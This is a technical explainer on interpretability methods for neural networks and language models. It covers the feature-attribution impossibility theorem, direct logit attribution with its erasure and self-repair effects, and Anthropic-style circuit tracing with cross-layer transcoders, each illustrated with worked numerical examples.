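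Both numbers are correct, because setting x to 0 changes the output by 1 and nudging x changes it by 0. With a single feature, completeness requires the attribution to be f(x) − f(x′), which depends only on the function's values at the input and the baseline. It doesn't measure the slope at x, which people who use attributions often want to know. A rejected applicant who reads that income counted for +1 may well try to earn a little more, but where the slope is zero, a small raise won't change the score.

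### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a general result about this gap in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024. The result covers every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients.

Complete and linear mean the same as they did for Shapley values, so the attributions add up to f(x) minus the average output over the baseline, and those for a sum of models are the sums of their attributions. The important case is a model made of separate one-feature functions,

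f(x) = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + g_d(x_d).

Feature j's attribution then comes from its own function alone, and completeness fixes it at gⱼ(xⱼ) minus the average of gⱼ over the baseline.

The theorem assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions that behave one way near x and another way further away. Functions made of a few linear pieces are enough, and neural networks can easily produce them. The theorem also assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood of x that the user is asking about, because otherwise the model has no room to behave differently at the baseline.

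Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user as someone testing a hypothesis, such as whether the output rises or falls when feature j increases slightly from its present value. The user sees the attributions and answers, perhaps with some randomness. The test's sensitivity is the probability of answering "rises" when that is true, and its specificity is the probability of answering "falls" when that is true, each for the least favourable model. Someone who ignores the attributions and answers "rises" 70 percent of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3, and the two add up to 1 for anyone who guesses this way, whatever the percentage. The theorem shows that when attributions are complete and linear, no test's sensitivity and specificity can add up to more than 1.

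### Bending the model out of sight

To prove this, we fix the model near the input and change it elsewhere until the attribution has any value we choose. Suppose the model has a single feature x, with the input at x = 2, the baseline at x = 0, and a neighbourhood from 1 to 3. Inside the neighbourhood, the output is either x, which rises, or 4 − x, which falls. Both equal 2 at the input. Between 0 and 1, we can draw a straight line from any starting height to the model's output at 1.

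| Output near x = 2 | Output at the baseline | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | −1 | +3 |
| Rises | 5 | −3 |
| Falls | −1 | +3 |
| Falls | 5 | −3 |

An attribution of +3 or −3 is compatible with either a rising or a falling output. We could also have obtained +100 by starting from −98. For a model with many features, we can add up one function of this kind per feature and choose all the attributions and local slopes independently.

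The proof then compares a rising model and a falling model with identical attributions. A test based only on the attributions returns "rises" with the same probability q for both, so its sensitivity is at most q and its specificity at most 1 − q. Giving the test the output at x as well wouldn't help, since that output is 2 in every row.

Changing the path doesn't help either. When the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's integral depends only on where that feature starts and ends, so every path, including those used by Guided and Spectral methods, gives the same attributions as the straight line. Moving the baseline to 1.9, inside the neighbourhood, does help, because the attribution is then +0.1 for both rising models and −0.1 for both falling ones. However, using a baseline this close more or less amounts to measuring the gradient.

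Several later papers misdescribe the theorem. Sarpong and Commey cite it as a proof that no method can have a small set of desirable properties at once. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) cites it as a proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist, but integrated gradients has both. The theorem rules out a guaranteed inference from attributions with these properties to the model's behaviour near the input.

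### Beyond the worst case

The most obvious objection to the theorem is that it concerns the worst case. A test fails the theorem's standard if it gives the wrong answer for even one pair of models, and the networks people train may rarely behave in the ways that cause this. The proof shows that an attribution can mislead the user, but not how often it does so in practice.

Bilodeau and colleagues also apply their results to two practical tasks. One is recourse, which means finding a change to a person's features that would improve the decision. The other is detecting whether a network relies on a spurious feature, such as a watermark that happens to accompany one kind of image. They conclude that once a task like this is well defined, running the model many times can outperform many attribution methods that are more complicated.

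Amoukou and Brunel (2025), in *Regional Explanations*, reach a similar conclusion about Shapley values in a different way. They find that these values don't reliably identify the features that matter locally, even with exact computation and independent features, so estimation error and correlated features don't fully explain the problem.

Another reply is that the theorem tests attributions on a task they were never meant for. An attribution compares the input with the baseline, and for a one-feature model it gives the exact difference in output, as it did for min(x, 1). This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it does little to justify how people use it. The defence is also weaker for models with several features, because a feature's share need not match the result of any single experiment, just as no experiment gave the 5 dollars in the revenue example.

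The theorem also doesn't apply to linear models, which can't bend. If f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, feature j's attribution is wⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ), and dividing by the known distance from the baseline gives the slope everywhere. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, extend this to models that are nearly linear. They show that any complete, linear method with the dummy property gives

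φ(x, f) = gradient × (x − x′) + a remainder,

and that for a method that doesn't react too violently to small changes in the model, the remainder is small if the model's curvature is small everywhere. For x₁ × x₂ at (1, 1), the gradient part is 1 for each feature and the remainder is −1/2 for each, so the remainder is far from negligible even for a simple product. How well an attribution reflects local behaviour therefore depends on how much the model curves between the baseline and the input. The attributions themselves don't reveal that.

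### Would plain gradients be better?

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) argue in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* that going back to gradients isn't enough, even though gradients do describe the neighbourhood of x. They start from the set of functions that the model might be, given its output at x, and ask whether an explanation makes that set less complex. They measure complexity by how well the functions in the set can fit random noise, a standard measure in learning theory.

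By this standard, a gradient is uninformative if we know only that the model is differentiable. A function can have slope +1 at x and turn downwards a tiny distance away, so knowing the slope doesn't limit how wildly the function can vary. SHAP is likewise uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth. Gradients become informative if we know that the model's slopes and curvature are small, and SHAP becomes informative if we know that the tree is shallow. Alternatively, the provider of an explanation can guarantee that it holds throughout a region around x.

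This standard is demanding because it asks what an explanation reveals about the whole function. Someone who only wants to know the effect of a tiny change can learn it from the gradient. But applicants make larger changes, so the proposal to guarantee an explanation within a region is sensible. It amounts to reporting how far the explanation stays the same as circumstances vary, which van Veelen wanted biologists to check for their coefficients.

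### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know and then querying the model. For the applicant, that means changing the income on her form to several nearby values and recording the score each time. For min(x, 1) at x = 2, two runs at 1.5 and 2.5 both give 1, showing that moving x by 0.5 in either direction doesn't change the output, which the attribution concealed. If changing a feature does change the output, the model may be relying on it spuriously, whatever the feature's share of the total.

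This takes more runs when the question covers many features or a wide range of values. The extra runs need very little compute for a program that scores loans but can need a lot for a large language model. Integrated gradients handles all the features at once, though Sundararajan and colleagues used up to 1,000 steps for a translation network. Running the model at a sample of points also leaves gaps between them, so the user still has to assume some smoothness. But the user can see what was tested, and more runs improve the answer, whereas more steps in the integral only bring the total closer to the change in the model's output, which was already known.

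### Giving up the exact sum

Taimeskhanov and Garreau go further. They consider the usual properties too restrictive and keep only linearity. They start with the simplest functions they can find, which equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, and choose the attributions for each one. They then approximate the model by a sum of such functions on many small boxes and add up the attributions.

In their introductory example with two features between 0 and 1, this makes feature 1's attribution the model's average output when x₁ has its actual value and x₂ varies over its whole range. For x₁ × x₂ at (1, 0), that gives 1/2 to x₁ and 0 to x₂, although the output is 0. The attributions no longer add up to anything in particular, but one can now measure the 1/2 by holding x₁ at 1, varying x₂ and averaging the output.

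However, the same rule has a serious drawback, because it can credit a feature that the model ignores. If the model returns x₂, the rule gives x₁ an attribution of 1/2, because the average output is 1/2 whatever x₁ is. Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that several existing methods result from different choices of attributions for the boxes. This choice replaces the choice of path and baseline and is also arbitrary, but a reader can at least inspect it.

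### Attributions and experiments in 2026

Caraker and colleagues show that even if an attribution describes its model correctly, its ranking of features can reverse when the model is retrained with a different random seed. This can happen when two features are strongly correlated, such as income and the ratio of debt to income, because one trained model may rely on the first and the next on the second. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68 percent showed this instability. The researchers also give a computer-checked proof that under such correlation no ranking can reflect each model, stay the same after retraining and put every feature in order all at once. Averaging over 25 or more models stabilises the ranking but leaves some features tied, and the average describes the training procedure rather than the particular model that rejected someone's loan application.

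*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares attributions from SHAP, integrated gradients and simpler methods with the effects of directly changing features inside language models. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as a long list of more readable features, few of them active at once. Most of the associations between attributions and effects disappeared after a statistical correction. The attributions did much better than chance at recovering a sentiment signal that the experimenters had inserted, but they failed to locate deleted signals. How closely the attribution methods agreed with each other did not predict how closely they agreed with the interventions, so a user can't validate integrated gradients by checking that SHAP gives similar numbers.

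*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) compares integrated gradients with ablation for the tokens in the written reasoning of two small language models, one from Google's Gemma family and one from DeepSeek. The correlation between the two methods was lower in a closer analysis of ten examples, which included every token, than in the main results. The paper suggests this is because most tokens have attributions near zero, where noise can easily outweigh the differences between them.

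## Splitting a language model's output by component

Direct logit attribution divides a transformer's logit among its attention heads and MLPs. Because the residual stream is already a sum, the method doesn't require a path, as integrated gradients does, or a rule for absent features, as Shapley values do. It takes a single run of the model and is a common way to look for the components behind a prediction.

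### From the residual stream to a logit

Let r be the final vector at the last position in the text. It is the sum of the last token's embedding (its starting vector) and the outputs of the heads and MLPs at that position.

Before computing the logits, the model normalises r to keep its size under control. In a common version of this step, it divides r by

σ = √(average of the squared entries of r)

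and then multiplies each entry by a learned constant. Let w be the candidate token's vector with those constants multiplied in. The logit is the dot product w·r, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, divided by σ. Since r is a sum, the logit is one too:

logit = w·r/σ = w·embedding/σ + w·c₁/σ + w·c₂/σ + …,

where c₁, c₂ and so on are the outputs of the heads and MLPs. The entry for component i is w·cᵢ/σ. An MLP's output is itself a sum over its neurons, so one can split its entry further. An older kind of normalisation also subtracts the average entry of r, which only changes w, and may add a constant, which gives the sum one more term.

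The sum is exact on every run because σ is a fixed number within a run. But σ depends on r, and so on every component. We can claim that removing a component would lower the logit by that component's entry in the sum only if we hold σ at its original value, as *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) does.

Suppose r is (1, 7), of which one head added (0, 6) and everything else added (1, 1). Then σ is √((1 + 49)/2) = 5. If w is (0, 5), the logit is 5 × 7/5 = 7, with 6 from the head and 1 from the rest. Without the head, r is (1, 1) and σ falls to 1, so the logit is 5. It drops by 2 rather than 6, even though no later component changed its output. In real models σ changes much less, but it rescales the whole logit. If σ falls by 2 percent, a logit of 15 rises by about 0.3, which is more than half the size of a head's entry of 0.5.

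The choice of logit matters too. Raising every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a head that adds 5 to the right token's logit and 6 to its closest rival's makes the right answer less likely despite its entry of +5. Researchers therefore often subtract the average logit over the vocabulary, or decompose the difference between two tokens' logits. Both adjustments only change w, so the sum stays exact. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) removed components from twelve models and compared the change in the raw logit with the change in its margin over other tokens. The two changes had opposite signs in up to 45 percent of cases. In two of the models, removing more components appeared to do less damage when measured by the raw logit.

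### The effect that an entry measures

McGrath and colleagues show that a component's entry is its direct effect. If we set the component's output to zero and keep every other output and σ at their original values, the logit falls by exactly the entry. An intervention therefore defines each term, unlike the terms in van Veelen's joke version of the Price equation. Because everything else stays fixed, the components can't interact, and their direct effects add up in any order, like the numbers of bricks laid by two bricklayers.

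An ordinary ablation also changes the outputs of later components, so the change in the logit is the total effect. Components at earlier positions in the text have no entry in the sum, because they can influence the last position only through heads that carry information there. A head that identifies who a sentence is about might be essential to the answer and still have a direct effect of zero.

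### Two heads with an entry of 3

A component's entry can also be much larger than its total effect. Suppose an early head adds 3 to a logit, a later head reads that contribution and adds −3, and the remaining components add 2, so the logit is 2. If we ablate the early head, the later head has nothing to cancel and adds 0, so the logit is still 2. The early head has an entry of 3 but a total effect of 0. Researchers call this erasure.

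In the second case, a head adds 3, the remaining components add 2, and a backup head adds nothing. If we ablate the first head, the backup adds 2, so the logit falls only from 5 to 4. The first head's entry is again 3, but its total effect is 1.

| Component | Entry | Logit after ablating it | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Erasure (logit 2)** | | | |
| Early head | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Erasing head | −3 | 5 | −3 |
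| The rest | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **Backup (logit 5)** | | | |
| First head | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Backup head | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| The rest | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The entries add up to the logit in both cases, but the total effects don't. The erasing head shows up in the sum as a −3, but you can't tell from the sum that the −3 is a response to the 3. If the later head added −3 whatever the early head did, the entries would be the same, yet ablating the early head would lower the logit from 2 to −1. The backup head doesn't show up at all, since its entry is zero until someone ablates the first head.

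In self-repair, later components partly make up for an ablation. Rushing and Nanda (2024) measure self-repair in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* as the change in the logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. This is 0 − (−3) = 3 in the erasure case and −1 − (−3) = 2 in the backup case.

### How researchers found self-repair

In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues described backup heads in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. The model had to complete sentences in which one of two people gives something away, so the right answer is the other person's name. When the team ablated the heads that normally copy this name, other heads began copying it. The team suspected that dropout was the cause, because it switches off random parts of the network during training and so might lead the model to develop spare heads.

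McGrath and colleagues found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla that was trained without dropout, so dropout is not a necessary cause. They gave the model 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they computed the direct effect on the model's top token, then measured the total effect by replacing the layer's output with its output on 15 other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, since ablating a layer might also disrupt later layers.

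To find out why, they computed the split again in the ablated model. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Late MLPs, which normally lower the top token's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. The size of the response was also fairly predictable there. At layer 23 of 32, a straight line relating the layer's direct effect to the compensation explained 92 percent of the variance. The earliest layers, by contrast, had large total effects and almost no direct effect.

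Those experiments ablated whole layers on one kind of prompt. Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens of the data used to train the Pythia models. For each head, they looked at the 2 percent of tokens where its direct effect was largest. They found self-repair in many later layers across several model families and sizes. It was usually incomplete and varied widely between tokens. Sometimes the logit rose when they ablated a helpful head.

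Part of the repair came from normalisation, as in the example where σ fell from 5 to 1. Rushing and Nanda tested this on one head in the smallest Pythia model they studied. When they replaced the head's output with one from other text, σ fell on 91 percent of the selected tokens, and when they replaced it with zeros, σ fell on all of them. They attribute perhaps 30 percent of self-repair to normalisation. The figure is rough because they divide the repair due to normalisation by the head's direct effect, not by the total repair, and limit each result to between 0 and 100 percent. They present it as a sign that the mechanism matters, not as a precise estimate.

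Much of the remaining repair came from a few neurons whose output had been cancelling the head's contribution and weakened when that contribution was removed. In Llama-7B, the most active of the 11,008 neurons in the final MLP layer made up for at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40 percent of cases. Different prompts involved different neurons, and Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

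In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2024) studied erasure in a four-layer model. They tracked the output of one first-layer head across 300 text samples. It stayed in the residual stream until the third layer, where six of the eight heads wrote its negative and removed about 91 percent of it. When the researchers hid the first-layer head's output from those six heads, 91 percent of it remained after the third layer's attention heads had run, instead of 12 percent. This shows that the six heads were responding to the first-layer head, which the sum alone could not establish.

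Janiak and colleagues then looked for prompts on which direct logit attribution would mislead. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". The first-layer head had a sizeable entry in favour of "bottom" over "top". But when they replaced the head's input with unrelated text, its entry hardly changed, so the head could not have been using the prompt to choose the word. They conclude that the head has no direct effect. In the usual sense of the term it does have one, but it is nearly constant, and later heads remove most of it. They studied only one head in one small model. They recommend averaging over varied prompts and checking entries with activation patching, which replaces a component's activity with its activity on another input.

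### What researchers have found since

Erasure seems to be an ordinary part of how many language models work. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what different layers add to the residual stream across about 100,000 tokens. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the vectors added by adjacent layers had an average similarity of about −0.2, while those added by layers further apart were mostly perpendicular or slightly aligned. Two independent random vectors with as many dimensions as Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream would almost never have a similarity as low as −0.1.

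The pattern is absent at the start of training and then strengthens. When Patrawala and colleagues scaled one layer's contribution up or down, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. They suggest that each layer adds candidate features and the next layer removes the unsuitable ones. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models don't show the pattern, so not every transformer needs it.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair has a single explanation. They asked four models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, to judge statements true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed in one fact. In every model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the effect on the verdict. They changed the values of these core neurons in steps, from their values on one statement to their values on its partner, and measured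 how later neurons and similar small units responded.

Of 81 later units, 68 changed their contribution in proportion to the change in the core neurons, and 52 of those pushed against the core. Straight lines fitted to three settings predicted the units' contributions at two others, with a typical error of 9 percent of a unit's range. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the compensation seen after an ablation is a weakening of opposition that was already present in the intact model.

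Suppose the backup head always adds 2 − (2/3)a, where a is the first head's contribution. It adds 0 when a is 3 and 2 when a is 0, as before. Its entry of zero is then the sum of a constant +2 and a −2 that opposes the first head, so it is an eraser with a constant added. A true backup, which responds only to a failure, might add nothing until a had nearly vanished. Fully ablating the first head gives the same result for both. Halving the first head's output could distinguish them, because the eraser would then add 1 while a true backup might still add nothing.

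The new account fits this task well, but it has been tested on little else. Ahmad and colleagues chose the units because their outputs make words such as "true" and "false" more or less likely. They also tested the account on the name-copying task in GPT-2 Small, where seven of the ten heads their intervention could reach followed the law. Normalisation explained at most 4.5 percent of the compensation they audited. Rushing and Nanda's larger estimate is compatible with this, because deleting a head's output usually shrinks the residual stream, while replacing a neuron's value with its value on another statement need not.

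Direct logit attribution misses a backup head because its entry is zero, and ablating the backup alone has no effect. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) therefore ablates the main heads first and then measures how much more each remaining head matters. In the worked case, ablating the backup changes nothing while the first head is intact, but lowers the logit from 4 to 2 after the first head is ablated. The paper compared this increase in importance with how much of the repair disappeared when a candidate head was frozen at its original output. The two were positively correlated in 11 of 12 tests, which covered four kinds of heads.

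### Following a contribution through later layers

Direct logit attribution credits whichever component wrote to the final vector, even if that component only passed on what an earlier one had computed. Several newer methods trace contributions through the later layers instead.

*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) splits the residual stream at some layer into chosen parts, such as one per head or one per input token, and carries each part forward separately. It freezes the attention weights, the normalisation scales and the activity of each MLP neuron at their values from the ordinary run. Once its attention weights are frozen, a head's output for a sum of parts is the sum of its outputs for each part, so the split stays exact. If the erasing head works by copying the early head's output with the sign reversed, its −3 now counts towards the early head's share, which becomes 3 − 3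 = 0 and matches the early head's total effect. In the backup case the first head would still get 3, because the frozen run doesn't show what the backup would do if the first head were removed.

An MLP neuron's output is harder to divide because the neuron is nonlinear. DePass scores each part by how strongly it pushes the neuron towards firing, then turns the scores into shares with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. If three parts have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their shares are about 67, 24 and 9 percent. The third part gets 9 percent of the neuron's output even though it contributed nothing to the neuron's input. Sharing in proportion to the scores would give it nothing. Both rules produce exact sums, so exactness is not a reason to prefer either one.

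DePass's contribution beyond exactness is therefore its experimental results. Hong and colleagues gave models questions together with false information, which cut the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on one dataset from 58 to 10 percent. They then masked the input tokens that, according to DePass, contributed most to an internal signal of untruthfulness. Accuracy recovered to 43 percent, compared with 26 percent when an earlier method chose the same number of tokens. DePass did better in most such comparisons, but the earlier method did better on another dataset with both Qwen2 models tested.

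*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) starts with the vector for the target token and carries it backwards through the frozen model, which gives a modified target vector at each layer. A component's score is the dot product of its output and the modified target vector at that point. This score includes much of the component's effect through later layers. Scoring every component takes one forward and one backward pass. On a set of long prompts, this took 129 seconds, compared with 5,371 seconds for activation patching.

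The method can also follow effects on the attention weights, but only by approximating the softmax inside each head, so the scores no longer add up exactly. When effects were traced back to the input, the average gap was 0.73, where zero means an exact sum. Multiplying each input by its gradient gave a gap of 1.01. The scores still agreed well with the results of interventions. Jantsch and colleagues scored all 1,024 heads of a Llama model on the name-copying task and compared the scores with activation patching. The correlation was 0.80, and the two methods shared 14 of their top 20 heads. Among heads with a real effect, they always agreed on its sign. This agreement is more useful for finding the heads that matter than an exact sum would be.

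Edin, Csordás and colleagues (2025), in *GIM*, correct gradients for a kind of self-repair that happens inside a single attention head. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three positions with values 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. The weights must add up to 1, so if we remove the first position's attention score, the second position gets all the weight and the output is still 1. Only removing both changes it. The two positions behave like the OR model from the discussion of Shapley values. The slope of the output with respect to the first score is

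0.5 × (1 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5) = 0,

so gradients miss both positions, just as single ablations do.

To fix this, GIM uses flatter attention weights when it computes the gradients. With weights of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, the same formula gives 0.45 × (0.55 − 0.45), or about 0.045, so the effect of the two positions shows up in the gradient. GIM also holds the normalisation scales fixed and halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities. Without the halving, each factor would get credit for the whole product, as price and units did in the revenue example when each was set to zero.

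GIM's attributions aren't guaranteed to add up to the output, because the altered gradients are no longer the model's true gradients. Edin and colleagues test the attributions by removing highly ranked tokens, which should change the output a lot, and low-ranked ones, which should change it little. GIM scored best in most combinations of the seven models and six datasets they tested, but flattening the weights sometimes made the results worse for one Qwen model. Edin and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't show that GIM's improvement comes from correcting for self-repair, since flattening the weights affects the gradients in other ways.

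### Splitting a probability

Users usually care about probabilities rather than logits, and a sum of logit contributions doesn't translate into a sum of probability contributions. A head that adds 1 to a token's logit raises the token's probability a lot if that probability is near 0.5, but hardly at all if it is already near 1. *IG-Lens* (Nguyen, 2026) splits the probability itself exactly, but by layer rather than by component.

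At each layer, Nguyen applies the model's final normalisation and output step to the current residual stream, as if the remaining layers didn't exist. This gives the probability p that the token would have if the model stopped there. A layer's contribution is the change in p since the previous layer. The changes add up because the intermediate values cancel:

(p₁ − p₀) + (p₂ − p₁) + … + (pₙ − pₙ₋₁) = pₙ − p₀.

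Nguyen derives these contributions from integrated gradients, using a path that runs through the residual stream at each chosen layer. When the output is a single probability, each segment's integral equals the difference between the probabilities at its endpoints, so the default version doesn't compute gradients.

In one example, a small Llama model answers that the capital of Vietnam is Hanoi. For the word "capital" in its answer, 0.96 of the probability appears by layer 12 of 16. For "anoi", the second half of the city's name, 0.59 appears only in the last layer. These numbers depend on which layers are included, because changes from skipped layers are counted toward the next included layer. The 0.96 for layer 12 may therefore include the work of several layers below it.

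The cancellation works for any list of numbers that ends with the final probability. This list is interesting because each p describes how readable the answer is at that layer. But the later layers compute from the whole vector, not from p, so a layer could do essential preparation for the answer without changing p, and its contribution would be zero. Nguyen concedes that the method ignores effects through later layers and likens it to an accounting identity. Nguyen recommends methods in the style of direct logit attribution to readers who want total effects, but McGrath and colleagues showed that those methods also give only direct effects. The paper proposes testing whether ablating the layers the method highlights lowers the probability most, but doesn't report running the test.

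### In defence of the direct effect

The early head's entry of 3 is still correct, because subtracting the head's output from the final vector and leaving everything else unchanged lowers the logit by 3. But the 3 does not measure the head's total importance.

The total effect is a better measure only for some purposes. Rushing and Nanda ask whether a head with a large direct effect is still important if later components fully compensate for its removal. Edin and colleagues answer with an example from Judea Pearl in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner at the same moment. Either shot alone would have killed him, so removing one doesn't change the outcome, but both soldiers are responsible. They also argue that a component that acts only after an ablation deserves no credit for the original output. Even if Archduke Franz Ferdinand would later have died of cancer had he survived the shooting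 in Sarajevo, cancer was not a cause of his death in 1914.

By that reasoning, direct logit attribution is right to give the first head in the backup case 3 and the backup head 0. The erasure case is less clear, because the later head had already cancelled the 3 in the intact run. Direct effects can show where a logit came from on a particular run, provided the reader looks for entries that cancel, but removing a behaviour by deleting a head requires knowing the total effect. Rushing and Nanda say that ablation usually still finds the most important heads, because repair is incomplete and a few heads matter far more than the rest. But it can misclassify borderline heads.

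Researchers also used direct logit attribution to discover much of the compensation that complicates it. McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect by splitting the logit before and after an ablation and comparing the entries. In the erasure case, the same comparison would show the later head's entry changing from −3 to 0, revealing a dependence that neither split shows by itself.

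## Exact sums inside a replacement model

Direct logit attribution shows how much an MLP added to a logit, but not what the MLP computed to get there. Looking at individual neurons helps only a little, because many respond to several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) split the MLPs into more readable parts and trace how earlier parts produce later ones. Their sums are exact at every step, but the parts belong to a second network trained to imitate the original model, so an exact sum may describe a computation that the original model doesn't perform.

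### Building the copy

A transcoder is a network trained to reproduce an MLP's output from its input. Its units, called features, far outnumber the MLP's, but a penalty during training keeps nearly all of them at zero on any given token. Features therefore tend to respond to something recognisable, such as the word "digital".

In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If a(k) lists the activities of the features at layer k, the reconstructed MLP output at layer l is

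ŷ(l) = D(1→l)·a(1) + D(2→l)·a(2) + … + D(l→l)·a(l),

where D(k→l) contains the vectors that layer k's features write to layer l. Training minimises the squared difference between ŷ(l) and the true output y(l), summed over all layers, plus the penalty on active features. The largest transcoder for Anthropic's 18-layer research model has 10 million features, of which 88 are active on an average token. Its reconstruction error is about 11.5 percent. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 30 million features, it is 21.7 percent.

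Swapping the MLPs for these reconstructions gives the replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's top next-token prediction matched the original's on 50 percent of test prompts. These prompts were fairly hard, because the researchers left out any where the original's top prediction was wrong or had a probability above 80 percent.

A copy that is wrong half the time can't explain a particular output, so the researchers build a corrected version for each prompt, called the local replacement model. They freeze the attention weights and normalisation scales at their values from the original run, and add the transcoder's error, y − ŷ, as a constant at every layer and position. The activations and logits then match the original model's exactly on that prompt.

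### Why the edges always add up

An attribution graph is a diagram of the local replacement model on one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's token embeddings, the active features, the errors and the output logits. The edge from feature s to feature t has the value

activity of s × w(s→t),

where w(s→t) measures how strongly the vectors that s writes push t, whether directly through the residual stream or by way of the frozen attention heads. With attention and normalisation frozen, everything between one feature and the next is linear. Since the residual stream is a sum, the edges into t add up to t's total input, which determines how active t is.

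Suppose a second-layer feature receives 1 from a token's embedding and 4 from the output of the first MLP, for an input of 5. Here are the edges for a good transcoder and a useless one:

| First-layer transcoder | Embedding | Features | Error node | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Useless | 1 | −7 | 11 | 5 |

The error node always supplies the difference between the MLP's real contribution and the transcoder's, so the total is right whatever the transcoder has learned. In the same way, any output can be written exactly as the temperature in Oslo plus a remainder. Ameisen and colleagues note that the exact match doesn't guarantee that the replacement model and the original use the same mechanisms.

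Error nodes have no incoming edges, so nobody can trace a contribution back through them. When the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware, written in scrambled letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The graph therefore couldn't show what had led the model to refuse.

Freezing attention also hides why a head attends to a particular token. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", a model will probably continue with "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" contributed to the answer, but not that a head attended to it because it followed "Aunt".

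### Scoring the graph

If the sum is exact for any transcoder, we need to know how much of it comes from error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues measure this with two scores, which *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines precisely. An edge's share is its absolute value divided by the total absolute value of all edges into the same node, so each node's incoming shares add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it.

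The replacement score is the total strength of the paths that run from the prompt's embeddings to the logit. All the other paths start at error nodes. The completeness score is more lenient. It averages the share of each node's input that doesn't come directly from an error node, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the logit.

Suppose a logit gets 0.6 of its input from a feature, 0.2 from an embedding and 0.2 from an error node, and the feature gets 0.75 of its input from an embedding and 0.25 from an error node. The replacement score is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.65. The completeness score is a weighted average of the share of each node's input that doesn't come from error nodes. That share is 0.8 for the logit, with a weight of 1, and 0.75 for the feature, with a weight of 0.6, so the score is (0.8 + 0.45)/1.6, or about 0.78.

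On one prompt that Ameisen and colleagues present as representative, the replacement score was 0.61 and the completeness score was 0.80. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the replacement score was 0.37. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and a small Llama model. Zhuo and colleagues report 0.617 and 0.902 for Qwen3-8B, using a transcoder that divides a fixed number of active features among the layers.

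Zhuo and colleagues also found that a transcoder can reconstruct MLP outputs less accurately and still get a higher replacement score. One version left 32 percent of the variance in those outputs unexplained and scored 0.589, while another left 28 percent unexplained and scored 0.577. They attribute this to the number of active features, which was 452 per token in the first version and 360 in the second, since more features provide more paths. Even a perfect score would show only that no errors remained, not that the features do what the MLPs do.

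Agreement on the next token is a stricter test than the scores, because errors can build up from layer to layer. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports 59 percent agreement for GPT-2 Small. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7 percent for a 0.6-billion-parameter model, but that figure is for the prompts under study, so it isn't comparable with Anthropic's 50 percent on hard prompts.

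### What the interventions confirmed

Ameisen and colleagues call a replacement mechanistically faithful if it gets its results the same way as the original model. They test this by changing features and checking whether that model responds as the graph predicts.

For the prompt "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has separate paths for the rough size of the sum and for its last digit. When the researchers reversed the sign of the features for a number ending in 6, the features on the last-digit path weakened, those for the size of the sum stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. This is good evidence for two separate paths, but the exact digits are harder to explain. The answer would end in 8 if the model had added 9 to itself (9 + 9 = 18). By the same reasoning, reversing the features for 9 should give 92 (6 + 6 = 12), but it gave 91.

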